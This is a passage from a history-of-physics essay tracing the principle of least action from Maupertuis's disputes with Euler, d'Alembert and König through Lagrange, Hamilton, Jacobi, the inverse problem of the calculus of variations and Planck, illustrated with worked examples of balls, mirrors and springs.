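If the clay is replaced with steel balls that bounce perfectly, the light ball rebounds at 1 metre per second and the heavy one moves off at 2. Maupertuis's formula gives this result too, but only if we first require the balls to separate as fast as they approached. The total is then 24, four times as much as for the clay. Without that requirement, the total is smallest, at zero, when neither ball changes speed, as though they had passed through each other. Maupertuis did say that he was minimising the action needed for a change that has occurred. Still, the material determines whether the bodies stick or bounce, and minimising the action only determines their speeds after that is specified.

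For bodies at rest, Maupertuis considered a lever. If weights of 1 kg and 2 kg sit at the ends of a light 3-metre bar, with the pivot z metres from the lighter one, a slight tip moves each weight along an arc proportional to its distance from the pivot. Maupertuis treated these arcs as speeds and minimised z² + 2(3 − z)², which gives z = 2, where the bar does balance. But as Veldman points out, an experimenter, not nature, chooses where to put the pivot.

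| Problem | What varies | What Maupertuis minimised |
|---|---|---|
| Light | the path | speed × distance, added up along the path |
| Collision | the speeds afterwards | mass × change of speed squared |
| Lever | the position of the pivot | mass × distance from the pivot squared |

### Can nature have a budget of action?

Maupertuis wrote of action as a fund that nature saves up. Veldman identifies three conditions this picture must meet: action must behave like a resource (budget), real processes must use the least possible amount of it (minimisation), and the principle must cover all physical processes (universality). The claim seems able to meet all three when stated in words, but the formulas caused problems.

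Euler noticed in 1753 that action has no natural zero and no natural sign. We can add a constant to the action of every path, or reverse all the signs and look for a maximum instead of a minimum, and the calculation will still give the same motion. The same changes would make a budget wrong, because a budget has to distinguish spending nothing from spending something, and paying from receiving.

The quantity that nature supposedly economises is also unclear. Mass times speed, summed along a body's path, equals mass times speed squared, summed over the time of travel, because each small distance is speed multiplied by time. Leibniz had called mass times speed squared the living force, or *vis viva*, and held that nature conserves it. In 1756 Patrick d'Arcy, a member of the Paris academy, asked which of the two was the true action of nature, and whether nature minimises or conserves it.

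The second half of d'Arcy's question is a weaker objection than it sounds. A puck sliding freely on a smooth curved surface keeps the same living force throughout, but its living force summed over time can still be smaller on the path it takes than on any other. Calling this sum an expense is odd, though, because the puck ends with as much living force as it had at the start.

Jean le Rond d'Alembert raised a related doubt in the *Encyclopédie*, the French reference work he edited with Diderot. He wrote in 1754 that, given space and time, "we can make as many mathematical combinations as we like" and call any of them action, but that this does not make the idea behind the word any clearer. Maupertuis could reply only that moving a heavier body, or moving it faster or farther, should take more action. That is reasonable, but mass times speed squared times distance also increases with all three.

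### Paths that are not the cheapest

The ball thrower example shows that a ball's actual path need not have the least action. With the same launch speed, a high lob reaches the same target in 4 seconds after peaking at 20 metres. Its action is 933 joule-seconds, more than the 867 of the flat throw and the 894 of the straight line, which no thrown ball follows. The action is stationary on both arcs. The ball's energy and the target's position are also the same for both, so the thrower determines which one the ball takes by choosing the launch angle. D'Arcy had complained, more generally, that least action alone does not always pick out a single path.

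Euler found a counterexample among bodies at rest. He described a bar that turns about its midpoint and carries a weight on its raised end, balanced so that the slightest push would upset it. In that position the effort, Euler's term for what we would call potential energy, is at a maximum. A defender of Maupertuis can answer that nature only tends towards a minimum, since the weight falls if someone nudges the bar and does not rise again by itself. This answer saves part of the original idea, but it implies that nature has an aim it can fail to achieve.

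Light in a curved mirror is harder to explain away, because nothing is about to fall. D'Alembert and d'Arcy both used this case, which Descartes's followers had already held against Fermat. In a round mirror with a radius of 1 metre, with the lamp and the eye half a metre to either side of the centre, the light goes by way of the top of the circle. If the point of reflection is a horizontal distance x from the top, the length of the route is

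√(1.25 + x) + √(1.25 − x)

| Distance x from the top (m) | Length of the route (m) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.236 |
| 0.1 | 2.234 |
| 0.3 | 2.220 |
| 0.5 | 2.189 |
| 1 | 2.000 |

The square of the length is 2.5 + 2√(1.5625 − x²), which shrinks as x moves away from zero in either direction. Every neighbouring route is therefore shorter than the one the light takes. Light travels through the air at the same speed on every route, so the neighbouring routes also have less action.

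An ellipse gives the same result without algebra. The points from which the distances to the lamp and the eye add up to 2.236 metres form an ellipse around the two. The mirror touches this ellipse at the top and bottom and lies inside it everywhere else, where the two distances add up to less. A flat mirror touching the ellipse at the top lies outside it everywhere else, so the same ray is then the shortest. Neither Maupertuis nor Euler seems to have answered this objection directly.

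The historian Matthias Schramm thought the mirror counterexample was decisive against Maupertuis's principle. Wolfgang Yourgrau and Stanley Mandelstam, in their book on variational principles, thought the same of another case in which the action is not a minimum, a particle orbiting under an electric force. Veldman disagrees with all three. A determined defender could have said that nature chooses the least action wherever the shape of the mirror allows a minimum, and that some mirrors do not allow one. The mathematics of minima was still too undeveloped to rule this out. Critics at the time did not treat the mirror as decisive either, and d'Alembert mentioned it only briefly among many other complaints. Euler knew that his methods found maxima as readily as minima, yet he supported Maupertuis for years, which would have been foolish or self-deceiving if the mirror were enough to refute the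 principle.

This is a good account of how people at the time reacted, but the defence is weaker than Veldman suggests. It may work for a mirror that is only a short arc near the top of the circle, but a complete circle allows a minimum, shown in the last row of the table, where the light runs along the diameter to the side of the mirror and straight back to the eye. If nothing blocks that route, light takes it and also takes the long route over the top. A preference for minima does not describe this behaviour, even with an exception for mirrors that allow no minimum.

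### Euler's attempt to unite the versions

Veldman considers the failure of universality the most important problem, because it ruled out the remaining defences. Maupertuis had claimed that his principle was better than Fermat's and Leibniz's because it applied to everything. But summing action along a path doesn't help with a balanced lever, where nothing moves and the action is zero, or with a collision, where the unknowns are speeds. He therefore used separate versions of the principle, which compare different alternatives and minimise different quantities. D'Alembert called such changes more or less arbitrary. He added that perfectly hard bodies change speed in an indivisible instant, so the time is zero and the action should be zero too.

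Euler saw the problem and tried to solve it in a 1753 paper on the harmony between Maupertuis's principles of rest and motion. He began with bodies in equilibrium, where he held that nature keeps the effort as small as possible. He then argued that "if the intention of Nature is to be as sparing as possible" with efforts at rest, this intention must extend to motion, provided that we add up the efforts over the whole duration of the motion.

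No theorem supports this step, because a path can have the least action over every short stretch without having the least action overall. Similarly, a great-circle route that goes more than halfway round a sphere is the shortest route between nearby points along it but not between its endpoints. Euler justified the step by assuming that nature economises action, which the principle was supposed to demonstrate.

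Euler also assumed that living force is conserved, meaning that a body gains it only by losing effort. In modern terms, potential energy is then a fixed total minus kinetic energy. Over motions of equal duration, the sum of the efforts is therefore a constant minus a multiple of the action. This makes the action largest where the sum of the efforts is smallest, although Euler had set out to show that nature saves action.

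Euler replied that the difference between a maximum and a minimum may seem large, but is "of no consequence in Nature itself". This is reasonable as mathematics, because a stationary value leads to the same motion either way. But Euler could connect rest with motion only by assuming that nature economises action, and he had to abandon that assumption to accept that the action could be a maximum.

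The conservation of living force also narrows the principle. Euler had already restricted the principle in 1744 to forces like gravity, which leaves out friction. The idea of a thrifty nature does not explain why nature should economise only when there is no friction.

Veldman concludes that mathematics refuted a metaphysical claim without help from experiment. This seems right for Euler's argument of 1753, since one can find the conflict by reasoning alone. It is less true of the theory as a whole, because Maupertuis's account of refraction was as consistent as Fermat's, and only a measurement of the speed of light showed that it was wrong.

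### The scientific dispute and the quarrel with König

Duchesneau's *Échanges entre académiciens de Paris et de Berlin au sujet du principe* separates the scientific controversy of the 1750s from the better-known quarrel over who discovered least action. In the scientific dispute, d'Alembert and d'Arcy argued with Maupertuis and Louis Bertrand about the principle's status in mechanics. D'Alembert took the principle seriously and praised Maupertuis for turning a vague idea of simplicity into a precise rule. He thought living force suited some of the problems better, and he accepted the principle for a limited range of cases, without the final causes, which he disliked. D'Arcy was more hostile and promoted a rival theory, in which the action of nature has a different formula and is conserved.

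The other quarrel was much more heated. Brunet's *Étude historique sur le principe de la moindre action* opens by remarking that no other principle of mechanics has caused such violent polemics. In March 1751 Samuel König, a mathematician and associate of the Berlin academy, published an attack on Maupertuis in a Leipzig journal. König argued that the principle was false and that Leibniz had stated it first, in a 1707 letter that König quoted. The academy asked to see the original, but König had only a copy, and his opponents accused him of forgery.

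Samueli and Moatti (2012), in *Euler en défense de Maupertuis à propos du principe de moindre action*, describe Euler's reply of 1753. Euler pointed out that König wanted readers to think the principle a chimera or, failing that, to credit it to Leibniz. He also argued that Leibniz had never found the quantity that nature economises. Leibniz's measure of ease depends on resistance, so it makes no sense for planets, which meet none, and Euler thought it was luck that Leibniz's rule agreed with least action for light. The same complaint applies to Maupertuis, whose rule gave the right angles for light only because he assumed the wrong speed.

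Voltaire had once recommended Maupertuis to Frederick the Great for the post in Berlin, but he took König's side in a satire, the *Diatribe du docteur Akakia*. He mocked a president who mistook an error in dynamics for an admirable discovery and had his academy condemn a man for disagreeing. Frederick was furious and drove Voltaire out of Prussia, and König lost his place in the academy. The satire badly damaged Maupertuis's reputation, but neither it nor the question of who wrote the letter bears on whether nature economises action.

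Maupertuis kept to his reading of the principle until his death in 1759. By then he was ill and under attack from many sides, including clergymen who preferred their own proofs of God, so his persistence is little evidence of the merits of the case. Euler's conduct is more revealing. He stopped connecting action with purpose after 1753, although he went on working for many years. In a 1760 letter to a German princess, one of a series on physics and philosophy, he praised Maupertuis as the discoverer of the principle but explained it without mentioning final causes, as a consequence of two bodies being unable to occupy the same place.

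Veldman takes this silence as a sign that the mathematics had changed Euler's mind. The evidence is indirect, since Euler never withdrew the claim in print and may have tired of the quarrel. But he was still writing for the public about the same principle, and he now derived it from the properties of bodies, much as Lagrange would soon derive it from the laws of mechanics.

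## Lagrange, Hamilton and Jacobi turn least action into a theorem, 1760–1843

Joseph-Louis Lagrange began as an ally of Maupertuis. In 1756, aged twenty, he told Euler that least action could solve every problem of rest and motion, and he sent the Berlin academy a paper on the subject. Caparrini reports in *Remarks on J. L. Lagrange's Méchanique analitique (1788)* that the paper was never published and is now lost. By 1788, when Lagrange published the *Méchanique analitique*, he had demoted least action to one theorem among several.

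As Pulte explains in *Jacobi's criticism of Lagrange*, the treatise deduces all of statics and dynamics from a different rule, the principle of virtual velocities. The rule considers an imagined, very small movement of bodies in any way their supports allow. If the bodies are in balance, multiplying each force by the distance its body moves in the direction of the force gives products that add up to zero. Maupertuis's lever has 1 kg at 2 metres from the pivot and 2 kg at 1 metre, so a slight tip raises the light weight twice as far as it lowers the heavy one, and the products cancel. Maupertuis had needed a special definition of action to get this result. To cover motion, Lagrange adapted an idea of d'Alembert's. He subtracted from each force the mass times the acceleration of its body, and the remainders obey the same rule as forces in balance.

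Mathematicians already knew that least action and the conservation of living force were theorems rather than axioms, but they had mostly proved them for particular kinds of system. Caparrini credits Lagrange with proving them for most mechanical systems at once. Lagrange had little patience with the old quarrel over whether nature minimises or conserves action, in which he thought people mistook "vague and arbitrary" names for the essence of nature's laws. He regarded least action as "a simple result of the laws of Mechanics" (in the translation Veldman gives), not as a metaphysical principle.

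### From stationary action to Newton's law

Lagrange also supplied the method that makes the proof short. Euler had found his curves of least action in 1744 using geometrical constructions, and he wanted to avoid them. Lagrange showed him in a 1755 letter how to vary a whole curve at once by algebra alone. The derivation below applies this idea to Hamilton's action, which came later and is easier to handle than the action Lagrange used.

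Take a particle of mass m that moves along a line. At time t its position is x, its velocity is v and its acceleration is a. Its potential energy V(x) depends on its position, and V′(x) is the slope of V. A rival path differs from the true one by εη(t), where ε is a small number and η is any smooth function of time that is zero at the start and the end. If η′ is the rate of change of η, the action of the rival is

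S = ∫ [½m(v + εη′)² − V(x + εη)] dt

The part of this that is proportional to ε is the first-order change in the action:

ε ∫ [mvη′ − V′(x)η] dt

We want η in both terms instead of η′ in one of them. The product mvη changes at the rate maη + mvη′, so the integral of mvη′ equals the value of mvη at the end, minus its value at the start, minus the integral of maη. Both end values are zero because η is zero there. The first-order change is therefore

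−ε ∫ [ma + V′(x)] η dt

The action is stationary if this is zero for every choice of η. Suppose that ma + V′(x) were positive at some moment. It would stay positive for a short while around that moment, and we could choose an η that is a small bump during that time and zero otherwise. The integral would then be positive, so the action would not be stationary. The same argument rules out negative values. Hence, at every moment,

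ma = −V′(x)

The right-hand side is the force, since a potential pushes a body towards lower values of V. The equation is therefore Newton's second law. For the 1 kg ball, V is 10 times the height, so the force is −10 newtons and the ball accelerates downward at 10 metres per second squared.

The same steps work for any Lagrangian L that depends on position, velocity and time, and they lead to the Euler–Lagrange equation:

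d/dt (∂L/∂v) = ∂L/∂x

When L is kinetic minus potential energy, the left side is ma and the right side is the force.

### The conditions of the theorem

Conversely, if Newton's law holds at every moment, the square bracket is zero throughout, so the first-order change is zero for every η. A path between two given positions at two given times therefore obeys Newton's law if and only if its action is stationary.

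The end points have to be fixed, because otherwise mvη need not vanish there. Suppose the ball leaves the hand at 0 seconds and we stop the clock at 2 seconds, but leave its final height open. The action is then stationary only if the ball is also at rest at 2 seconds. This requires a throw at 20 metres per second, which reaches its peak of 20 metres at that moment. Its action is −133.3 joule-seconds, far below the −33.3 of the ball that returns to the hand. The returning ball has the least action only among flights that end where it ends, and the principle does not explain why it should end there.

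The force must also come from a potential. Friction does not, since it depends on which way a body is moving. But the potential may change with time, as it does for a charged particle between plates whose voltage is rising. In a lecture that Clebsch (2009) edited as *Hamilton's Integral and Lagrange's Second Form of Dynamical Equations*, Jacobi counted this as an advantage of Hamilton's principle. The older principle relies on the conservation of energy, which fails when the potential changes.

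The theorem covers only the first-order change, so it does not establish whether the action is a minimum. It also does not guarantee that exactly one path joins the two end points.

### Hamilton and the lavish spending of action

In *On a general Method of expressing the Paths of Light* (1833), Hamilton ranked least action among the highest theorems of physics but rejected the idea of economy that had inspired it, remarking that "the quantity pretended to be economised is in fact often lavishly expended". His example was an eye placed off-centre inside a hollow reflecting sphere, where it can see itself in two opposite directions. If the sphere's radius is 1 metre and the eye is half a metre from the centre, light travels 1 metre to the nearest point of the mirror and back, and 3 metres to the farthest point and back. Maupertuis's critics had used a curved mirror in the same way, but in Hamilton's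 example a single eye sees by the shortest and longest routes at once.

Hamilton called the second route the longest of any, but it is a saddle point, since a wandering route would be longer still. This mistake does not affect his conclusion. He proposed to drop the word "least" and call the principle the law of stationary action.

Hamilton still left room for purpose. He wrote that we cannot suppose God designed the universe to save action, but he allowed that the design might include "simplicity of some high kind". That idea is closer to Leibniz's most determined path than to Maupertuis's claim that nature uses as little action as possible, and it is consistent with the mirror example.

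Hamilton was more interested in what the principle could be used to calculate. He studied how the action changes when the end points move, and called the result the law of varying action. In the derivation above, this means keeping the term mvη at the ends instead of setting it to zero. If the thrower catches the ball 10 centimetres higher, still after 2 seconds, the action changes by about −1 joule-second, which is the ball's momentum at the catch, −10 kilogram-metres per second, times 0.1 metres. Anyone who knows the action for every pair of end points can therefore calculate the momentum, and from it the motion, without solving Newton's equation separately for each case.

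### Jacobi's correct form

Hamilton extended the method in two essays on dynamics in 1834 and 1835, and Carl Gustav Jacob Jacobi soon took it up, as Nakane and Fraser describe in *The Early History of Hamilton-Jacobi Dynamics 1834-1837*. In lectures of 1842–43, which appeared in print in 1866, Jacobi, in *Dynamik*, complained that even the best textbooks stated the older principle of least action in a way no one could understand. They told the reader to minimise mass times speed times distance, but did not explain what speed to give a body on a path it never takes. Jacobi used the conservation of energy to eliminate speed and time. If E is the total energy and ds is a small distance that a body moves, the quantity is

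∫ √(2(E − V)) √(Σ m ds²)

where Σ means that we add up m ds² for all the bodies. Jacobi commented that it is hard to find a metaphysical cause for the principle in this true form.

He did not explain why, but the formula suggests a reason. If two 1 kg bodies move 3 and 4 centimetres, the second square root is 5, whereas adding a separate amount for each body would give 7. A thrifty nature would therefore have to economise on a quantity with no obvious meaning as an expense.

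Veldman cites this comment as a sign that mathematicians had stopped reading such principles as evidence of purpose. But in his next sentence Jacobi added that the equations of motion also follow from minima of quite different kinds, which are much more appealing in this respect. He objected to one formula as a candidate for a metaphysical cause without claiming that every candidate must fail, so his comment is weaker evidence for Veldman's point than it seems.

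Jacobi was blunter about Euler, who had been unable to prove the principle for bodies that attract one another and had appealed to sound metaphysics instead. Jacobi replied that no metaphysics, sound or otherwise, shows this, and that the name "least action" had misled Euler. He thought earlier writers had made too much of the mere existence of a minimum. In his view, every problem has one, and the principle is useful because it identifies the quantity being minimised.

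### Where the minimum ends

Jacobi also worked out how far along a path the action remains a minimum. When a problem gives the two end positions, we have to solve for the starting velocity, and there may be several solutions. As the end point moves further along the path, two of these solutions may become equal. According to a theorem that Jacobi published without proof, the action stops being a minimum at that point, which mathematicians now call a conjugate point.

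For a planet with a given energy, two ellipses usually lead from one position to another. They merge when the line between the positions passes through the empty focus, the one without the Sun. The Earth's orbit is nearly a circle, so its empty focus is close to the Sun, and the Earth reaches this point after about half a year. Beyond that, its path no longer has the least action, though nothing about its motion changes.

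A weight on a spring makes the calculation easy. Let a 1 kg weight slide without friction along a rail, with a spring that pulls it towards the centre. Its potential energy is ½mω²x², where ω is 2π divided by the period. We compare its true motion over a duration T with a rival that differs by half a sine wave, A sin(πt/T), which is zero at both ends. The first-order change vanishes because the motion obeys Newton's law, and the potential has no terms beyond the second order, so the whole change in action is

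½m ∫ (η′² − ω²η²) dt

The squares of the sine and the cosine both average ½ over the duration. The change is therefore

(mA²T/4) × (π²/T² − ω²)

The first term in the bracket comes from the detour's extra kinetic energy, and the second from its potential energy, which is subtracted. As T grows, a detour of a given size requires less speed, so the first term shrinks. The two terms are equal when T is π/ω, half a period.

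For n half waves, n²π² replaces π². The table gives the change in action, in joule-seconds, for a period of 2 seconds and an A of 1 metre.

| Duration (s) | One half wave | Two half waves | Three half waves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.7 | 18.5 | 43.2 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 7.4 | 19.7 |
| 1.5 | −2.1 | 2.9 | 11.1 |
| 2.5 | −5.2 | −2.2 | 2.7 |

For motions shorter than 1 second, every entry would be positive. Any deviation is a sum of such waves, so the true motion has the least action. For longer motions, some deviations lower the action and others raise it, so the true motion is a saddle point. It is never a maximum, because a deviation with enough waves always raises the action.

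The table shows a zero because a weight pushed away from the centre returns after exactly 1 second, however hard the push. Adding a half wave to one such swing gives another true swing with the same end points and the same action.

Gray and Taylor prove the general version for a particle moving along a line. A second particle leaves the same place at the same time with a very slightly different velocity. If the two meet again, their first meeting marks the conjugate point. The action is a minimum for motions that end before that point and a saddle point for motions that end after it. The particles can meet only if the force pulling them back grows with distance somewhere, as a spring's does. Two balls thrown at different speeds in uniform gravity separate at a steady rate and never meet, so the ball's action is a minimum however long it flies.

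These results are a problem for the view that the weight aims at a small action. The spring pulls in the same way before and after the first second, but whether the motion has the least action depends on the stretch of time we choose. The motion from 0.5 to 1.4 seconds has the least action, although the motion from 0 to 1.4 seconds does not.

Gray and Taylor point out that a weaker claim is always true: a path obeys the laws of motion exactly when every sufficiently short piece of it has the least action. Defenders of nature's economy could fall back on this claim, but it keeps little of the distant goal that made least action look purposeful. The pieces can be as short as we like, so the end each one supposedly serves is only an instant away. Jacobi said that his limit had no importance for mechanics in the narrower sense, since the equations of motion require only that the action be stationary.

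### Does the derivation rule out purpose?

Where the conditions of Lagrange's proof hold, Newton's law and stationary action each follow from the other, so the proof does not show that local laws produce the motion without any purpose. Equivalence is symmetric and cannot determine which law explains the other, as Glick points out about later attempts to derive least action from quantum theory. Lagrange had good reason to begin his treatise with virtual velocities, since they also cover friction and bodies at rest, but their wider scope is not evidence about whether nature has aims.

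If being derivable from local laws ruled out aims, it would also rule them out for a chess program and for the person playing against it. Every step of the program follows from local laws governing the currents in a computer, yet the program compares moves and picks the one with the best score.

Jacobi's remark about starting velocities is a reason not to specify a motion by its end points alone, but it does not give the past any general priority. The end points sometimes fail to determine the motion. If the weight on the spring is at the centre at the start and again 1 second later, swings of every size fit. If it must instead be 10 centimetres from the centre after 1 second, no swing fits. But the final position and final velocity together would determine the motion as completely as the initial ones do, because Newton's law can be run backwards.

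Butterfield (2004), in *Between Laws and Models*, draws a more modest conclusion. The variational principle may suggest final causes, but the equivalent Euler–Lagrange equations suggest efficient causes, and he considers this reading just as good. In a world with only forces derived from potentials and no purpose, the action would still be stationary on every path. Finding that it is stationary in our world is therefore not evidence for or against purpose.

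Yourgrau and Mandelstam, whom Glick quotes, go further and hold that the choice between the two forms of a law is only a matter of convenience, and that metaphysical speculation about the action principle is scientifically unintelligible. The equivalence of the two forms is not enough to establish this, because two theories can predict all the same motions and still explain them differently.

The equivalence is consistent with Leibniz's position, since he held that efficient and final causes each give a complete account of the same events. He could have accepted the whole derivation, but he would have needed evidence for a wise designer other than the form of the law.

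## Many quantities for one motion, from Helmholtz to Planck, 1886–1941

Lagrange and Hamilton started from a quantity and derived the motion that makes it stationary. In the 1880s mathematicians began to work in reverse, starting from the equations of a motion and asking whether there is a Lagrangian whose sum over time that motion makes stationary, and whether there is only one. This is called the inverse problem of the calculus of variations. According to *New progress in the inverse problem in the calculus of variations* (2014), the German physicist Hermann von Helmholtz first proposed it in 1887, although Sonin had solved the case of a single equation a year earlier.

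The answer matters for the dispute over purpose because anyone who thinks that nature aims at a small action has to say which quantity it aims at, and a motion is usually consistent with more than one.

### Several quantities for a steady motion

Suppose a puck slides 4 metres across smooth ice in 2 seconds, with no force acting on it. By Newton's law, it moves at a steady 2 metres per second. Its Lagrangian is half its mass times v², where v is its speed. The constant factor doesn't affect the comparison, so we can add up v² over the 2 seconds. The table compares the steady motion with two alternatives that cover the same distance in the same time. In one, the puck moves at 1 metre per second for the first second and 3 metres per second for the next. In the other, it stays still for half a second and then moves at 2.67 metres per second.

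| Quantity added up over time | Steady | 1, then 3 m/s | Wait, then 2.67 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| v² | 8 | 10 | 10.7 |
| v⁴ | 32 | 82 | 75.9 |
| √v | 2.83 | 2.73 | 2.45 |
| v | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The steady motion minimizes the sum of v² and also the sum of v⁴. If we vary the path by a small η, the sum of v⁴ changes to first order by the sum of 4v³η′. When v is constant, this equals 4v³ times the change in η from start to end, which is zero. The same argument works for other functions of v. Among forward motions, the steady one has the largest sum of √v, so one could equally well describe the puck as maximizing a quantity. The sum of v is the distance, which is the same for every path and so doesn't distinguish between them.

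v² and v⁴ pick out the same motion but rank the two rival paths differently, with the waiting path worse by v² and better by v⁴. A free puck never takes either path, so we cannot learn which ranking is right by watching it. Researchers who try to infer an AI system's reward from its behaviour face a similar ambiguity.

### The thrown ball without its potential energy

Euler had noticed that adding a constant to every action leaves the motion unchanged. More generally, the motion stays the same if we take any function of position and time and add its rate of change along the path to the Lagrangian. Summed over time, this rate of change equals the function's value at the end minus its value at the start. That difference is the same for all paths with the same end points, so their actions all shift by the same amount.

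The 1 kg ball that returns to the hand after 2 seconds has the Lagrangian ½v² − 10h. Take the function 10th + 50t³/3, whose rate of change is 10h + 10tv + 50t². Adding this gives

½v² + 10tv + 50t² = ½(v + 10t)²

The new Lagrangian doesn't contain the height. On the true flight v is 10 − 10t, so the Lagrangian is 50 throughout and the action is 100 joule-seconds instead of −33.3. For the flights that go half as high and 1.5 times as high, the action changes from −25 to 108.3, which is still 8.3 above that of the true flight. Feynman explained the ball's path as a compromise between gaining height early and not moving too fast. That explanation relies on the height term, so it depends on how we choose to write the action.

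Some alternatives differ by more than a shift. The ball's flight also makes the sum of

v⁴/24 + 5hv² − 50h²

stationary. The Euler–Lagrange equation for this expression is (½v² + 10h)(a + 10) = 0. The first bracket is the ball's energy, which is 50 joules and not zero, so a must be −10, as it should be. Nobody would propose this expression as something nature saves, but the motion fits it just as well. For a single equation of motion with one position variable, there are always infinitely many such Lagrangians.

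### Helmholtz's conditions and Douglas's answer

With two or more variables, there may be no Lagrangian. Helmholtz gave conditions that a set of equations must meet to be the Euler–Lagrange equations of some Lagrangian exactly as written. When each body's equation is written with every term on one side and all the coefficients are constant, the first body's position must affect the second body's equation exactly as much as the second body's position affects the first's. The same goes for accelerations, but the effects of velocities must be equal and opposite. A body's own velocity therefore cannot appear in its own equation, which rules out ordinary friction. When the coefficients vary, the conditions also contain their rates of change.

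Equations that fail this test can sometimes pass after a harmless rewriting. Let two bodies have positions x and y, and write x″ and y″ for their accelerations. Suppose that

x″ = y and y″ = −x

The test requires the effects of the positions to be equal, but here they are equal and opposite, so the equations fail. Multiplying the second equation by −1 doesn't change the motion, but the pair then passes, with the Lagrangian ½x′² − ½y′² + xy. The second body's kinetic energy has a negative sign in this Lagrangian.

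*The inverse problem of the calculus of variations for discrete systems* (2017) separates Helmholtz's original question from the later version, usually credited to Hirsch, in which we may replace the equations with combinations of themselves. The coefficients in these combinations can depend on time, position and velocity. *The inverse problem in the calculus of variations* (2020) calls the table of coefficients a multiplier and requires it to be invertible, so that we can always recover the original equations.

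In 1941 the American mathematician Jesse Douglas solved this version completely for two equations, dividing them into four main cases. Some pairs have many Lagrangians and others have none. A pair with none is

x″ = −yx and y″ = 0

Here x is the position of a weight on a spring, and the spring's stiffness equals y, the position of a second body that moves at constant velocity, unaffected by the weight. The first combined equation is p times the weight's equation plus q times the second body's, and the second is q times the weight's plus r times the second body's. Reciprocity between the positions requires px = qy. Douglas's conditions also require p and q to stay constant along any motion, so the rates of change must satisfy px′ = qy′. In general x and y do not change in proportion, so both equations can hold only if p and q are zero. The weight's equation then drops out of both combinations,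 so no multiplier works.

If we treat y as a given function of time rather than a second body, the weight does have a Lagrangian, ½x′² − ½yx². Whether a variational law exists can therefore depend on what we count as part of the system.

Mathematicians are still working on larger systems and on systems with constraints. *Variational Inverse Problems for Second Order ODEs with and without Constraints* (2026) warns that the usual method does not suit certain constraints on velocity, such as the one that keeps a wheel from slipping sideways, because they produce reaction forces.

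### Friction and Bateman's mirror

A weight on a spring with friction obeys

ma + cv + kx = 0

where c is the strength of the friction and k the stiffness of the spring. For a single equation of this kind, Helmholtz's test requires the coefficient of the velocity to equal the rate at which the coefficient of the acceleration changes. The mass is constant, so c would have to be zero. But if we multiply the equation by e^(ct/m), the coefficient of the acceleration becomes m e^(ct/m), which grows at the rate c e^(ct/m), and this is exactly the new coefficient of the velocity. The equation passes, and its Lagrangian is

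e^(ct/m) (½mv² − ½kx²)

If friction halves the size of the swing every 10 seconds, the factor in front quadruples in the same time. The same Lagrangian describes a weight on a spring without friction, where the weight gathers stationary matter and both its mass and the spring's stiffness quadruple every 10 seconds. The two weights move identically, and we cannot tell from the Lagrangian which one we have.

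In 1931 Harry Bateman used another method, which avoids the growing factor by adding an imaginary second weight at position y:

L = mx′y′ + ½c(xy′ − x′y) − kxy

Varying y gives the equation with friction for x. Varying x gives my″ − cy′ + ky = 0, which describes a mirror weight with negative friction, whose swing doubles in size every 10 seconds. The quantity mx′y′ + kxy stays constant, as though the mirror weight gained whatever the real one loses. In a laboratory, the energy the real weight loses heats the air and the spring.

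The idea behind the mirror works for any equation, even one made up at random. We move all the terms to one side, multiply them by a new variable y, and use the product as the Lagrangian. Varying y then gives back the original equation. So if we may choose any quantity and add any variables, we learn nothing about a system from being told that it makes some quantity stationary.

The claim becomes informative when we restrict the form of the Lagrangian in advance. Requiring it to be the kinetic energy of the real bodies minus a potential energy rules out friction and the one-sided spring. A restriction can also narrow the choice between quantities that fit the same motion. To a passenger on a train moving alongside the puck at 2 metres per second, the steady puck appears to stand still. The sums of v² for the three paths drop from 8, 10 and 10.7 to 0, 2 and 2.7, so the gaps between them stay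 the same. The sums of v⁴ become 0, 2 and 8.3. By this measure, the waiting path was the better of the two rivals as seen from the ice, but it is the worse one as seen from the train. If every steadily moving observer must find the same gaps, the quantity has to be v², apart from constant factors and added terms that do not affect the comparison.

### Planck's highest law

By the time of Helmholtz's work, least action had spread well beyond mechanics. *A Sharper Image* (Stern, 2020) reports that Helmholtz called it a *leitmotif* dominating the whole of physics. Its strongest advocate was Max Planck, the founder of quantum theory. In an essay that Glick quotes, Planck called it the law that probably comes "closest to the ideal goal of theoretical research".

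Planck (1915) explained why in *Eight Lectures on Theoretical Physics*, which he gave in New York in 1909. Within mechanics, he considered the principle equivalent to several others, such as d'Alembert's. But it also covers electricity and heat, and he held that it governs every known reversible process, meaning one that could run backwards. Energy is also conserved in all these processes, but its conservation does not determine how they unfold.

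Planck's examples show how much freedom the principle leaves in the choice of Lagrangian. He derived Maxwell's equations for electric and magnetic fields in empty space by treating the electric energy as kinetic and the magnetic energy as potential, and remarked that the reverse would also work. For a gas, he compared two methods. One describes the gas's state by volume and entropy and uses minus the energy as the Lagrangian. The other, due to Helmholtz, replaces entropy with a hidden coordinate whose rate of change is the temperature, and uses minus the free energy (energy minus temperature times entropy). Planck said that one could not decide between the methods by studying reversible processes. He preferred Helmholtz's because it reduces heat to motion and so helps to unify physics, rather than because of any quantity the gas minimises.

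Friction and electrical resistance are irreversible. Planck followed Helmholtz in adding them as outside forces, and he admitted that only irreversible processes occur in nature. But he held that these consist of vast numbers of disordered elementary processes, each of which is reversible. His claim for the principle is therefore about the elementary processes, and it is stronger than any claim Bateman's mirror could support, because it doesn't allow imaginary partners.

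Planck also knew that the principle determines little until someone specifies the Lagrangian. He called this a special problem and "a rich field for further theories and hypotheses". He saw relativity as a partial solution, since it determines how the Lagrangian depends on velocity. For a free particle of mass m, the Lagrangian is −mc²√(1 − v²/c²), where c is now the speed of light. At everyday speeds this is very nearly ½mv² minus a constant. As with the puck and the train, the information comes from requiring the law to hold for all steadily moving observers. In *Max Planck as Scientist*, Einstein credited Planck with showing that least action is as fundamental in relativity as in classical mechanics.

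None of this requires purpose, but Planck later used the language of purpose. In a lecture that the Vatican Observatory's *Religion and Natural Science* dates to 1937, he said that the photons in a ray of light "behave like intelligent beings" and always choose the curve that takes them most quickly to their goal. Science-Education-Research's *photons select the path which will take them most quickly to their goal* quotes the passage and points out that a photon cannot know in advance what materials it will pass through. "Always" is also wrong, since in Hamilton's example of an eye looking at itself in a hollow mirror, light reaches the eye by a slow route as well as a quick one.

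The comparison seems to conflict with Planck's lectures of 1909, in which he described the history of physics as the steady removal of human elements. "Force", for instance, originally meant the effort of a muscle. He meant mainly the senses, so he did not quite contradict himself. But Poincaré had already complained that least action makes a molecule sound alive, and the same complaint applies to Planck's description of photons. The complaint is about wording, and the example of the ball supports it, because we can remove the height from the ball's action, and with it the apparent trade-off, without changing the flight.

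### Mach, Petzoldt and unique determination

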